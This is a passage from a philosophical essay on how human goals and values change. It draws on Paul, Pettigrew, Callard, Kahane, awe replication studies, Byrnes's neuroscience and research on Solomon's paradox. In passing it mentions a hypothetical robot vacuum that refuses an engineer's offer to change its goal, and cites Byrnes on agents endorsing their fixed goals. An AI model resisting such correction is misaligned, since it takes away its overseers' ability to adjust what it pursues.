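The student can drop her course after a fortnight, but other changes are harder to try out. In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about most. Her main example is having a first child. Suppose a woman deciding whether to have one knows that staying childless would be worth 60 to her on some scale.

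| | Easy-going child (probability 0.7) | Difficult child (probability 0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | ? | ? | ? |
| Stay childless | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A woman deciding whether to have a child may know the exact probability of each outcome, but to calculate an expected utility she must also assign each outcome a value. Paul argues that she cannot do this until she knows what it is like to be the parent of her own child. Surveys of parents would show how people fared on average, not how she would fare, and if she simply followed them she would no longer be using her own judgment to decide.

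Even if she could fill in the blanks, the table doesn't specify which standards to use for the scores. Having the child may change her values, so a life that would score 40 by her present standards might score 90 by the standards she would have afterwards.

Paul proposes that the woman ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she will become, instead of guessing how good it will be. Callard objects that a preference for having new preferences is as good a reason for emigrating as for having a child. Paul could reply that the woman may want to discover parenthood in particular. But then something about parenthood must already attract her, perhaps because she has looked after a niece, and she begins to resemble the music student who already enjoys a few bars.

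Richard Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tries to show that the calculation can still be done. A person who doesn't know how much she will value something can treat that as one more uncertainty. If the woman thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she would come to rate parenthood at 100 and a 0.2 chance that she would rate it at 50, her estimate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. Pettigrew proposes that she use the values of her past, present and future selves, each with a weight. Here are some invented figures for a woman who wanted a big family when she was twenty.

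| Whose values | Have a child | Stay childless |
|---|---|---|
| Her self at twenty | 80 | 20 |
| Her present self | 40 | 60 |
| The later self each choice would produce | 90 | 70 |
| Total with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 63 | 55 |
| Total with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 | 49 | 57 |

She should have the child under the first set of weights but not under the second. So the method gives her an answer only once she knows how much weight she should give to her past self and to the mother she might become. It also makes the strong assumption that her past, present and possible future selves all score their lives on a common scale.

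This shows that a choice can be reasonable even if it will change the values it was based on. But the sum includes only the score a future self would give her life, regardless of what she values. If a drug would make the woman ecstatic about counting bathroom tiles, her later self might score that life at 100. If she gave all the weight to later selves, she would be like the agent that wants whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. She could avoid this by giving the tile-counter no weight, but she would need a reason other than the scores.

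Callard replies to Paul that a decision table is the wrong tool, because it treats a change that people work at for years as if it happened in one moment. Her objection fits music and classics well. It fits parenthood less well because, although a woman can practise by looking after her niece, she cannot have a child gradually.

### Opting, converting and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, called choices of this size *opting*. As Callard reports, Ullmann-Margalit thought that someone who opts to marry, emigrate or have a child "straddles two discontinuous personalities", and that any advice must arbitrarily favour one personality's reasons over the other's. She did not conclude that such people are irrational, because a choice can be made irrationally only if there is a rational way to make it, and she doubted that there was one.

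She compared opting with *converting* and *drifting*, and much of what changes people seems to fall under the last two. A convert, in the ordinary sense, may feel that the new faith seized him and that he never chose between two lives. A man who drifts takes a summer job in a fishing town, stays for the winter because the rent is low, buys a share in a boat, and at forty finds that he cares about the harbour more than about anything he planned to do, though no step was a big decision. Bailey (2023) describes people who discover that their tastes have changed, like someone who would once have recoiled from an afternoon of birdwatching and now finds herself eagerly looking for her binoculars.

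Callard does not count drifting as aspiration. Nor does she count a young woman who goes to Europe to "find herself" as an aspirant, unless she is trying to find something more specific. But Callard told an interviewer, Richard Marshall, that she suspects nobody ever acquires a value entirely passively, though she had not been able to produce an argument for this. The fisherman gives her suspicion some support, because he had to learn the work and pay attention to the place, and he would not have come to love the harbour if he had stayed in his room for twenty years. He did these things to catch fish, though, and was not trying to become someone who loved harbours.

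### Three hard cases

A young manager admires his ruthless boss and wants to be like him. Firing people makes him feel sick, and he is ashamed of that. He copies the boss's manner, rewards himself after each hard meeting, and asks the boss for feedback. After a few years he no longer has to pretend, and he enjoys ruining a rival. He has gone through the same stages as the music student.

Callard would deny that the manager aspired to anything. Rosen (2019) explains in *Matt Rosen ’20 reviews a recent book through a philosophical lens* that, in her view, someone can have the ambition to become a gangster but cannot aspire to become one. Aspiration is a way of learning what is valuable, and "you cannot learn what is not the case", as she said to Marshall. By *ambition* she means pursuing a goal whose value one fully grasps beforehand, such as a million dollars. That doesn't describe the manager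 either, because he had only a dim idea of what his boss enjoyed. She also holds that people are responsible for bad values because they failed to aspire to better ones. That seems a strange reason to blame the manager, who worked hard to acquire his bad values.

She can define aspiration as she likes, but her definition separates the student from the manager only because music is worth loving and ruthlessness is not. Nothing in how they went about acquiring these values distinguishes them, so neither could tell from their own efforts whether they were aspiring. Asking their later selves would not help either, because the manager will be as pleased with the result as the student is.

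A different question is whether a vow to change means anything if the person then backslides. Justin White's *Backsliding and Bad Faith* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023) discusses Samantha, who has spent years apologising when she wasn't wrong, just to keep the peace. She vows to stop, but the next time voices are raised she apologises again. White thinks her vow can still mean something, because how people think of themselves can change before the world looks different to them. Samantha now thinks of herself as someone who stands her ground, but when a room is tense, it still looks to her as if somebody ought to apologise. Her disappointment when she gives in distinguishes her from a man who makes excuses by saying "that's not who I am" after every outburst, with no interest in changing.

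A person can be partway to a new value for a long time and may never arrive, and it can be hard to tell whether she has started. Callard's leading example is Alcibiades, the Athenian politician in Plato's *Symposium*, who is ashamed of his life whenever he listens to Socrates but goes back to it as soon as he leaves. She regards him as an aspirant who fails. Wolfson finds little evidence that Alcibiades saw anything good in the philosophical life, and thinks he was pursuing Socrates rather than philosophy. Someone can be ashamed of his life without yet having any idea of a better one, whereas Samantha has some idea of what she would gain.

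In the last case, an impatient man moves in with his mother because she has dementia and nobody else can care for her. She asks the same question forty times a day, and at first he answers irritably. Over four years he learns that correcting her frightens her, that she is happy when he sings, and that very little of what he used to hurry over was urgent. By the end he enjoys her company for its own sake, and he is gentler with everyone. Although he never aspired to become wiser, most people would say that he had.

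It may even have helped that the man looking after his mother wasn't trying to change, because his attention was on her. Callard points out that someone who aspires to be kind has to monitor her own progress, so when she hurts a friend, part of her attention goes to how badly her efforts are going.

People can also aspire without growing noticeably wiser. The music student has learned to appreciate something worthwhile, but she might be as foolish about money, love and other people as she was before she enrolled. Callard's theory is better at explaining how much of a change is a person's own work. If two children learn to love the same piece, Callard gives more credit to the one with no musical family, little talent and no free time, even if both end up hearing the same things in it.

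## What it is to see one's place in the world, and whether seeing it changes people

The impatient man became gentler because he came to understand his mother. Flint meant something broader when he wrote that people can become more aware of the world and their place in it. His robot vacuum would keep cleaning even if it had a floorplan of the entire Earth with its exact position marked. So if seeing their place in the world changes what people want, they must be seeing more than their position on a map.

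Suppose Ruth owns a hotel and wants it to be the grandest in the district. She once wanted grandeur because it brought in guests, but now she wants it for its own sake and would accept a smaller income to have it. If her friends told her she had lost sight of her place in the world, they could mean at least five different things.

| What Ruth may be failing to see | How she might come to see it |
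|---|---|
| How small she is in space and time | She spends a night at an observatory |
| What her actions do | A chemist finds the hotel's waste in a river where villagers fish |
| That other people are as real as she is | She notices that Ana, who has cleaned the rooms for years, is limping |
| That her standards are an accident of upbringing | She stays in a valley where nobody admires hotels and families compete over cattle |
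| That her self will end, or is not what she takes it to be | A doctor gives her two years to live, or a Buddhist friend persuades her that there is no lasting self |

Any of these experiences might change what Ruth wants without giving her a reason to change, just as the electrodes changed what the Dutch patient wanted to hear.

### The size of the universe

The observable universe is at least 93 billion light years across and contains about 300 sextillion stars. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane, 2013) gives these figures and describes some of the gloom that the universe's size has inspired. Pascal wrote that the silence of infinite space frightened him. The young Bertrand Russell thought that, without God, we must build our lives on "unyielding despair". Thomas Nagel remarked that thoughts of our smallness seem closely connected with the sense that life is meaningless, but that the connection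 is unclear.

Kahane argues that size doesn't affect what things are worth in themselves. If pain is bad because of how it feels, then the same pain is equally bad in a giant and in someone six inches tall, and in a tiny universe and an infinite one. Size also doesn't affect whether anything is objectively valuable. If the scientific picture of the world ruled out objective value, it would do so even if the universe were as small as a matchbox. Russell later changed his tone about size too, pointing out that Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus.

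Suppose Ruth tries to account for the size of the universe by dividing the worth of everything on Earth by some enormous number. Her hotel now counts for almost nothing, but so do the local hospital and her daughter's happiness, and their ranking hasn't changed. Similarly, if an engineer divided every number in the vacuum's utility function by a billion, the vacuum would still clean the same rooms. If Ruth multiplies everything by zero instead, all her options tie, and she has no more reason to give up the hotel than to keep it. She also has no reason to be upset, because, as Kahane notes, if nothing matters, then the fact that nothing matters doesn't matter either.

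He accepts that a thing's value can sometimes depend on its surroundings. For example, a broken antique statue is worth more if few others survive. But if there is life only on Earth, this would increase our value, because a larger and emptier universe makes life rarer. We don't yet know whether there is life elsewhere.

### How a wide view corrects attention

Kahane explains the feeling of insignificance by separating significance from value. Something is significant if it deserves attention given everything else in view, so its significance can fall when more comes into view, even though its value stays the same. Someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident shouldn't fret about a stain on his suit, though the stain is as bad as it was before. A tragedy that fills pages of a town's newspaper may get only a footnote in a history of the county.

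A wide view can therefore correct Ruth's attention without adding a premise to her reasoning about what is worth wanting. Suppose she has lain awake for a week because the hotel across the lake has put up a handsome new awning. A night at the observatory might help her see the awning as trivial. But the stars don't make it trivial, since space is nearly empty and contains very little else to care about. Kahane points out that one person in agony matters no less in a vast empty hall than in a closet. If the hall were full of people in agony, each would get a smaller share of anyone's concern. There were already more than seven billion people when he wrote, so he concluded that other people make an individual insignificant.

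The awning is trivial compared with Ana's limp. If the observatory helps Ruth, it probably does so by interrupting her worrying long enough for her to think about something else.

It could also mislead her. Kahane observes that another person's suffering loses its emotional hold when we see it from even a modest height, because we see less of it. A view that took in everything would include the suffering in full. Ruth might come down from the observatory caring less about Ana as well as the awning. The emperor Marcus Aurelius often told himself to look at human affairs as if from high above, partly to remind himself how little fame is worth. But he was a Stoic and already believed that good character is the only true good, so he knew which concerns he wanted to shrink. Someone without that belief might look from the same height and decide that her honesty mattered as little as her reputation.

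Bernard Williams thought that worries about cosmic significance were confused, because our activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view. Kahane replies that Williams failed to distinguish how much one takes into account from where value comes from. Even if human concerns are the source of all value, a person can still consider everything that has value at once and ask how her own affairs compare. This seems right, but comparing the hotel with everything else of value will help Ruth only if she already has some idea of whether grandeur is valuable.

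### What one's actions do

A person who is negligible on the scale of the universe can still greatly affect a village downstream. Kahane similarly argues that humanity as a whole does not need to move galaxies to matter. Even a supernova is unimportant if it affects nothing of value.

If Ruth already cares about the villagers, she will read the chemist's report and fit a filter, but her final goals will stay the same. If she cares only about grandeur, the report will matter to her only if a scandal might spoil the hotel's reputation. Hume's argument covers both cases. A robot vacuum that detected its wheels were marking the carpet would also change its route without changing its goals.

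But Ruth might love the hotel as the pride of the whole district, believing that everyone there is glad to have it. She would then learn from the report that the thing she loved does not exist, and she may stop being devoted to the hotel, just as the granddaughter stopped being devoted to a man who turned out to be an informer. So learning what one's actions do can remove a final goal without supplying a new one.

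### Other people are as real

Everyone knows in some sense that other people are real. A swindler who befriends widowers knows it, since he depends on their hopes and fears. Yet he might never think that their hopes give him any reason to treat them well.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from what he called the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than another's. The argument would apply to Ruth as follows.

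1. It matters whether Ruth is in pain, and not just to her.
2. Ana is like Ruth in every respect that makes Ruth's pain matter.
3. So it matters just as much whether Ana is in pain.

Ruth can reject the first premise by saying that she dislikes being in pain but has never claimed that anyone else should care. Sidgwick recognized this reply and accepted that the argument could not persuade an egoist who consistently gave it.

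In practice, it is difficult to be that consistent. When a surgeon kept Ruth waiting for six hours with a broken wrist and laughed about it, she disliked it and also thought he was wrong not to care. Anyone who has felt this sort of indignation seems to believe that their pain gives other people a reason to act, and so already accepts something like the first premise. The next step in the argument is for Ruth to apply to Ana the belief she already holds about herself. In Williams's terms, she would be deliberating from what she already cares about, but she could still end with a new final goal, Ana's good for Ana's own sake.

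She could also restore consistency by giving up her indignation, much as the man with the suit could give up any one of his three beliefs. Few people seem able to do this when someone has hurt them. The vacuum has no such choice to make. If a child blocks its path, its plan fails, but it has no belief that the child ought to care about clean floors, and so no belief to extend to anyone else.

The argument doesn't settle how much weight Ruth should give to other people. If she divided her concern equally among seven billion people, her daughter would get one part in seven billion, and hardly anyone would call Ruth wiser for that. Kahane's point about attention raises the same difficulty, since he thinks the more things there are to value, the less we can care about each. But Ruth's attention is useful mainly where she can do something, such as sending Ana to a doctor this afternoon, and she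 can't do much for most of those seven billion people.

### An accident of upbringing

In the valley where families compete over cattle, Ruth meets people who are as sensible as she is and find her ambition comical. She realises that if she had been born there, she would probably have wanted the biggest herd.

This need not trouble Ruth, any more than it troubles a man to know that he would have loved a different home town if he had grown up there. Nagel wrote that from the outside our births seem accidental and our lives pointless, while from the inside our lives seem "monstrously important". Ruth can take either view, but she can't work out from the difference between them which of her aims to keep. Kahane is similarly untroubled by the fact that humanity exists by accident. Other beings, perhaps better ones, might have evolved instead, but this is no reason to think that the people who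 did evolve matter less.

The visit does threaten any goal that Ruth thinks is correct for everybody. If she thinks that all sensible people admire a grand hotel, the valley is evidence against her, because it is full of sensible people who don't. But if she simply loves her own lake, she isn't making a claim about what all sensible people admire, so she has nothing to take back.

But almost every goal has an accidental history. Ruth's mother taught her to be generous to strangers, and a different mother might not have. Even her new doubts about hotels depend on her having taken that particular holiday. If she gave up every goal she owed to luck, she would have almost none left. She needs some other way to decide which goals she was lucky to acquire.

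Walker (2013), in *Rehabilitating Theoretical Wisdom*, defends Aristotle's idea of *theoretical wisdom*, a sound understanding of fundamental questions. He argues that one part of it, an understanding of human nature and the human good, helps people to live well. His model is a doctor who has studied anatomy and also treated patients for years. She notices symptoms that a doctor with only experience would miss, and she can judge other people's advice about treatment. Similarly, a person who understands what is good for human beings will notice more about her circumstances. She will also be less attracted by bad ideas about how to live, because she can explain what is wrong with them.

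If there is such an understanding, Ruth could judge both the hotels and the cattle by it. But doctors agree about health far more than people do about the good life. Walker correctly replies that disagreement doesn't rule out an objective account, but this doesn't help Ruth find one.

Walker also does not argue that understanding will reform someone whose goals are bad. In his account, a child learns *that* some actions are worth doing before she understands *why*, as the girl who grew up sharing food did. He expects the later understanding to improve a decent person's judgement and help her resist temptation. It would have much less to build on in someone who never learned that those actions were worth doing.

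### A self that ends, or was never there

If a doctor gives Ruth two years to live, she will have to change her plans. She may cancel the new wing, which would take ten years to build, and finish the ballroom instead. A robot vacuum makes a similar adjustment when its battery is low and it cleans a nearer room. Having less time changes which goals Ruth can reach without settling which are worth having.

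But people often live with goals they have never ranked. Ruth has told herself for years that she will spend more time with her daughter once the hotel is finished. With two years left to live, she can't do both, so she has to decide which matters more, perhaps for the first time. Her final goals could change as a result. She could also decide to spend those years on the hotel, since knowing that she will die soon gives her a reason to choose but doesn't settle which goal she should put first.

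Buddhist philosophers have traditionally made the more radical claim that no lasting self lies behind a person's changing thoughts and feelings. Derek Parfit reached a similar view through thought experiments about divided brains and duplicated bodies. He held that a person's survival is nothing more than certain physical and psychological connections over time, and that survival matters less than we tend to suppose.

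Suppose Ruth is saving for her old age while Ana can't afford a doctor. Ruth thinks this is reasonable because she will be the one who spends the money. If she is linked to that old woman only by a chain of memories and habits, not by any deeper fact, her reason for favouring the old woman over Ana looks weaker. Some Buddhist writers go further and argue that, since no lasting self owns any suffering, there is no reason to prevent only one's own.

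This argument weakens a reason for selfishness, but it still depends on the premise that suffering is bad. Someone who doesn't accept that premise could conclude instead that suffering doesn't matter because nobody is there to suffer. Or Ruth could keep her savings goal as a preference she doesn't try to justify, just as she could say that she cares about her own pain without justifying that.

The argument's effect on Ruth's love of grandeur depends on what she wants. If she wants to own the grandest hotel herself, doubts about the self might weaken her desire, since it is partly about her. If she would be just as pleased to see someone else run the hotel splendidly, those doubts need not affect her desire.

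A person can also accept the argument without it changing how they feel. A woman might agree over dinner that she has no lasting self and still wake that night terrified of losing it. Buddhist traditions usually combine the argument with years of meditation, which suggests that hearing the argument isn't enough.

### Experiments on feeling small

The experience of smallness is probably the easiest of these five kinds of insight to produce in a laboratory, and psychologists have studied it as part of awe. They define awe as a response to something vast that a person can take in only by adjusting her ideas. People who feel awe often report a *small self*, agreeing with statements such as "I felt my sense of self shrink".

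*A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects* (Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues, 2026) summarises five influential studies of awe and concern for others that Paul Piff and colleagues published in 2015. Among 1,519 people, those more prone to awe tended to be more generous. The other four studies were experiments. In one, 75 people recalled an awe-inspiring natural scene, something they were proud of or an ordinary recent event, and those who recalled the natural scene made more ethical choices in imagined dilemmas. In another, with 264 people, those who watched films of grand scenery expressed more concern for others. In a third, people who watched slow-motion water droplets or threatening natural scenes such as tornadoes gave away more money in a sharing game. In the last, people who looked up at tall trees rather than at a campus building helped more when a researcher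 dropped some pens, and felt less entitled.

Graziosi and colleagues set out to learn how these effects work but couldn't reproduce them. Their first three experiments, run in 2018 and 2019, used several ways of producing awe.

| What participants did | People | Measure | Average after awe | Average in the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched a film of Yosemite National Park | 625 | Questionnaire on helping, from 1 to 5 | 3.24 | 3.24 after funny animals, 3.21 after an interview |
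| Wrote about a time when nature filled them with awe | 570 | The same questionnaire | 3.33 | 3.32 after a happy memory, 3.29 after describing a morning routine |
| Rose in virtual reality from a university building until they could see the whole Earth | 91 | "Moral circle" score, for how widely their concern extended | 42.4 | 44.3 after the same journey in reverse, 42.7 after sitting in a white room |

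None of these differences was statistically significant, although people who watched the Yosemite film felt more awe. They rated it at 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 5.0 for those who saw the animals and 4.3 for those who saw the interview. They were also more likely to say that their sense of self had shrunk.

The questionnaire may have been a poor test. It asks people how they generally behave, such as whether they help best when others are watching, and four minutes of mountain scenery could hardly change that. The virtual-reality experiment did test real behaviour by having a research assistant drop pens, as in Piff's study. Awe made no significant difference there either, but with only about thirty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

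In 2025, Graziosi and colleagues therefore repeated Piff's recall experiment with the original materials and 188 people, two and a half times as many as before. Those who recalled an awe-inspiring scene again felt more awe and a stronger presence of something greater than themselves, but their answers to the ethical dilemmas didn't differ significantly from those of the other groups. If awe had no effect, chance would produce differences at least that large about one time in seven. This counts against the original finding more than the questionnaires do, though a small effect could still exist. Graziosi and colleagues chose experiments they could repeat online, so they didn't directly repeat the ones with the sharing game or the trees.

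Other evidence is more favourable. *Awe Sparks Prosociality in Children* describes two preregistered experiments with 159 and 353 children aged 8 to 13. Children who watched an awe-inspiring clip were more likely than those who watched a joyful or neutral one to spend time on a tedious task to help an outside group, and to donate what they had earned in the experiment. These sacrifices were small but real. Perhaps children respond differently from adults, or perhaps a task done on the spot is a better measure than a questionnaire about one's character.

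It is also unclear whether feeling small is what makes people kinder. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* defends this explanation, but also cites research in which threatening kinds of awe made people with low self-esteem less helpful. In *Dispositional Awe Positively Predicts Prosocial Tendencies*, people prone to awe tended to be more helpful. Feeling more connected to others and having more empathy explained part of this link, while feeling small explained none of it. That result fits Kahane's view that other people matter here more than size does, but it relies on correlations between traits, so it can't show which causes which.

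Pooling the studies does not remove this problem. *The relationship between awe and prosocial behavior* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines 221 studies with almost three million participants. Its search covered both people's general proneness to awe and awe induced by researchers, and its terms for prosocial behaviour included altruism, empathy, fairness and dislike of inequality. An average over such different things could show that awe and kindness tend to go together, but not that awe led anyone to want something new for its own sake.

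### An hour and a life

The virtual-reality experiment also shows that people can feel more connected without a clear change of outlook. Participants who saw the Earth from space felt much more connected to other things than those in the white room (4.0 against 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). But they were not significantly more likely to believe that everything in the world is interconnected, or to describe themselves as close to other people. If the experiment had measured only feelings, it would have seemed much more successful.

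Graziosi and colleagues designed the ascent to imitate the *overview effect*, the awe and sense of unity that some astronauts report after seeing the Earth from space. A headset in a university laboratory may be too weak an imitation. But astronauts' own accounts are hard to interpret, because they experience much more than the view. They train for years, risk their lives with a few close colleagues, and come home to audiences who want to hear how space has changed them. An astronaut who takes up environmental work afterwards may have acquired a new final goal in orbit, or may have cared about the environment since childhood and now be able to use their fame to help.

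Ruth's case suggests that her later choices are a better test of whether her goals have changed than how she says she feels. Suppose she comes home from the observatory in tears and cancels the order for a chandelier. If she orders it again on Monday, her attention shifted for a weekend and her goals stayed the same. If a year later she still spends the chandelier money on Ana's medical bills, even though she has forgotten what the stars looked like and no guest will ever hear of it, then some of what she wants has probably changed. Researchers who measure generosity a few minutes after a film cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

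Walker would not expect a film to do much. He thinks that understanding the human good slowly trains a person's judgement, as anatomy trains a doctor's, and that she doesn't need to think about that good each time she acts. In his view, this takes sustained practice with hard questions. He may be right, but he supports the claim mainly with the comparison to medicine, and researchers would have to measure whether teaching people ethics improves their conduct.

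Still, a change that lasts only an hour can matter if the person acts on it in that time. Suppose that on the night she comes home, Ruth promises the villagers a filter and agrees to inspect the river with them every month. By spring the awe has gone and she rather regrets the promise, but she keeps it. She learns the fishermen's names and hears which of their children have been ill. In time she may care about the river for their sake, and would give them, rather than the stars, as her reason.

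## The features of human minds that let goals change

Ruth came to care about the river because she kept a promise and got to know the fishermen. A robot vacuum could go with her every month, record everything she saw and heard, and still come home with the same goal. Since both would have the same information, the difference must come from what her mind does with it.

Several features of human minds might explain this. But a feature may let a goal change without understanding playing any part. The Dutch patient could come to love Johnny Cash's music only because his brain was able to form new loves, but an electric current triggered the change.

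### Wants that grow out of rewards

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified drives, such as eating when hungry and avoiding pain. The other part includes the cortex and, in his view, starts life more or less blank. It learns from signals that the drives produce, much as a program in *reinforcement learning* learns from a reward that its programmers define. This picture is simplified, and Byrnes presents it as his belief, not as settled science.

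On this view, a girl learns to want to play the piano. She hits some keys, likes the noise, sees her grandmother smile, and tries again. After a few years she wants to play even when nobody else is home. Her genes supplied only the signals that made the noise and the smile rewarding, and in a house without a piano she would have come to want something else.

The signals can train her wants without being what she wants, so setting them off need not have been her real goal all along, held in a deeper goal slot. In the same way, Michelle learned to want to revive plants through the pleasure it gave her, though pleasure was not her goal.

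This kind of learning can change a person's final goals, but it works the same way whether the new goals are good or bad. The girl's brain registers her grandmother's smile and the pleasant noise, and it would have done so even if her grandmother had been smiling at a cruel joke.

People also lack a stored answer to many questions about what they want. A father knows at once that he wants his daughter to be healthy. But if an estate agent asks whether he would rather have a garden or a shorter journey to work, he may have to make up an answer from whatever comes to mind. If he has just seen an apple tree in blossom, he will probably choose the garden. Psychologists call this *constructing* a preference. He may then live in the house for twenty years and come to care about apples. Good arguments and good sales pitches are both most likely to influence him while he is still deciding.

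### Conflicts, and desires about desires

Flint remarked that becoming wiser often involves finding something in oneself that makes no sense and resolving it. A mind with several goals has more of these inconsistencies to find than a mind with one, but only if, like most people, it has no fixed way of weighing its goals against each other. A robot vacuum whose designers had fixed those weights would settle any conflict between its goals by calculation.

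When people's desires conflict, they can also want one of them to prevail. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving, one who wants to be rid of it and one who is content to have it. He called a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*, and he thought that wanting some of one's desires to prevail over others was essential to being a person. The woman who wishes she did not want her colleague to suffer also has a second-order desire.

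Such a desire lets a person use what she learns about her motives to judge them. When she discovers that her malice began on the day her colleague won a prize, she can count that against it. The contented addict has no such desire, so he could learn exactly where his craving came from and not mind.

But in a planner like the vacuum, second-order desires would come from the goal itself. Byrnes explains why in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). An agent with a reason to keep its goal, like the vacuum that refused the engineer's offer, would approve of that goal for the same reason if it ever reflected on it. He thinks such an agent might be torn between two of its goals, but doesn't think this would lead to the inner battles people have. If human second-order desires worked the same way, the malicious woman would be glad of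 her malice, because it makes her colleague's downfall more likely.

### Other people's approval

Byrnes thinks people escape this circle because they care what others think of them. He proposes that the brain has a drive he calls *approval reward*. When two people are paying attention to each other, each feels good if the other seems pleased and bad if the other seems displeased. The drive also responds when nobody else is there. A woman who picks up litter on an empty beach may feel a little of the pleasure she would have felt if a friend had seen her. He guesses that this happens to most people thousands of times a day.

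Because the drive responds to thoughts, it can reward a person for having a wish before he gets anything he wished for. A timid man may feel proud of longing to be braver when he imagines his friends learning about it. Byrnes concludes that people endorse, roughly, the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds. On this account, people have no general reason to keep a desire just because they have it, so the man will be happy to outgrow his love of comfort if his friends would admire him for it.

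The proposal would also explain how people keep going before they value what they are working towards. Byrnes describes someone who saves money for three months to buy a car. Byrnes suspects that the saver is already enjoying himself, and not just enduring something unpleasant for a later reward, because he tells his friends about the plan or imagines telling them. Callard's music student may have got through her first symphonies partly in this way and partly because of the chocolate.

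Approval can also keep goals in place. Flint's conformist spent half his life doing what the neighbours approved of. If Byrnes is right, the same drive may have helped to free him once he cared more about the widow's good opinion than about theirs.

The evidence for approval reward is weaker than the evidence that people seek approval, which nobody doubts. Byrnes traces approval reward to a few cell groups, but he calls their existence a hypothesis and says that nobody has worked out all the details. The idea can also explain too much. If a woman leaves the only church she has ever known and loses nearly all her friends, one could say that she wanted the approval of an author she admired, or of friends she hoped to make. This explains a good deal if she had been reading that author for years and had often blushed at what he would think of her, but if we think up someone whose approval she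 wanted only after she has left, it explains as little as the sceptic's vague deeper goal. Byrnes does say that desires about desires come mostly, not exclusively, from approval.

Even where he is right, approval is only as good a guide as the people who give it. The young manager who learned to enjoy ruining rivals had his boss's approval at every step.

### Feelings about things that have not happened

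Caring about absent friends is part of a wider ability to have feelings about imagined situations. The woman with a job offer abroad has listed the salary, the flat and the distance from her brother. When she then pictures herself phoning him on his birthday, hearing his children in the background, and saying that she can't come this year either, she is close to tears.

A fixed-goal agent can foresee outcomes without learning anything new about how to score them. But the woman doesn't know how she will feel about the telephone call until she imagines it. This may be why imagination can create a desire as well as remove one, as Williams said.

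Imagined feelings are often wrong, as when people dread parties and then enjoy them. These feelings also depend on what a person happens to imagine. If the woman had pictured a quarrel with her brother's wife, she might have accepted the job that evening. But imagination lets a fact she already knew, such as the distance, affect what she wants.

### Looking at one's own life as an outsider would

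King Solomon was famous for his advice to others but managed his own affairs badly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested whether most people are like him. They asked 104 students in romantic relationships to imagine a partner admitting to sex with a close friend. Half imagined this happening to themselves, and half imagined it happening to their best friend. The students then said how much more they needed to know about the situation, how important it was to look for a compromise, and how far they had considered other people's perspectives. They also listed ways things might turn out.

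Students who thought about a friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher, a very large difference for psychology. Part of this difference may not reflect wisdom. People know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, so they can reasonably want more information about it. And someone who decides to leave an unfaithful partner without looking for a compromise may be acting wisely.

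Their next experiment avoids the first of these problems. Grossmann and Kross asked 120 students to imagine the same betrayal, happening either to themselves or to a friend, and spend a minute trying to understand the feelings involved. Some of those who imagined it happening to themselves used "I" and "me" as much as possible. Others used their own names, so a student called Laura would ask why Laura felt this way. Those who used their own names reasoned more wisely than those who said "I", and did not differ significantly from students thinking about a friend, though with only about thirty students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Laura knew just as much about her own relationship whether she used "I" or her name. If that change of wording could shift her answers about compromise and other people's perspectives, she must have constructed them at least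 partly on the spot.

The gap between self and friend is probably much smaller than the first experiment suggested. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined 20 samples from six papers and found an average gap of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). If scores follow a bell curve, someone thinking about a friend's conflict would outscore someone thinking about their own about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The gap was 0.48 in samples of fewer than 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. This difference could arise if researchers published small studies mainly when they found a gap, but Lin, Zheng and Wang did not test for this because they had so few papers.

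Culture may also matter. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, asked Chinese and American adults to recall a current or past conflict, either their own or a close friend's. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how useful various ways of thinking would be, such as imagining oneself as an observer.

| Participants | Average for own conflict | Average for a friend's conflict |
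|---|---|---|
| Americans, first study | 3.58 | 3.74 |
| Chinese, first study | 3.92 | 3.97 |
| Americans, second study | 3.55 | 3.80 |
| Chinese, second study | 4.00 | 4.03 |
| Chinese, third study, after recalling an ordinary activity | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| Chinese, third study, after recalling something awe-inspiring | 3.97 | 4.16 |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that many Chinese people may feel a close friend's troubles as their own, so thinking about those troubles gives them little distance. The figures are consistent with this, but in the first study the difference between the two countries' gaps was not statistically significant.

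In the last two rows, people who recalled something awe-inspiring gave wiser answers about a friend's conflict than people who recalled an ordinary activity, but their answers about their own conflicts were no wiser. These are the most surprising results in the table, because if awe makes people less wrapped up in themselves, it should help them most with their own quarrels. Going by these results, Ruth's night at the observatory might make her a better adviser to the hotelkeeper across the lake without helping with her own worries about the awning.

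Nobody knows exactly why distance helps. In *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022) studied 399 people and found that differences in positive mood and in *self-transcendence*, roughly a concern with more than oneself, statistically accounted for the gap. This fits the idea that people reason badly about their own conflicts because they are upset and preoccupied, but this kind of analysis can't prove causation.

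People can practise taking distance from their own experiences. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) asked Canadian adults to keep a diary for a month, some in the first person and some in the third. A second experiment lasted a week and added a group whose instructions did not mention pronouns. *Training for Wisdom* reports that in both experiments, which had 555 participants in total, writing in the third person led to wiser reasoning about difficult encounters with other people. Grossmann described the changes as "incremental shifts", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Training to Wisely Navigate Social Conflicts*, and the data suggested that they came partly from participants focusing on more than themselves. The comparison groups also kept diaries, so diary-keeping alone is unlikely to explain the result.

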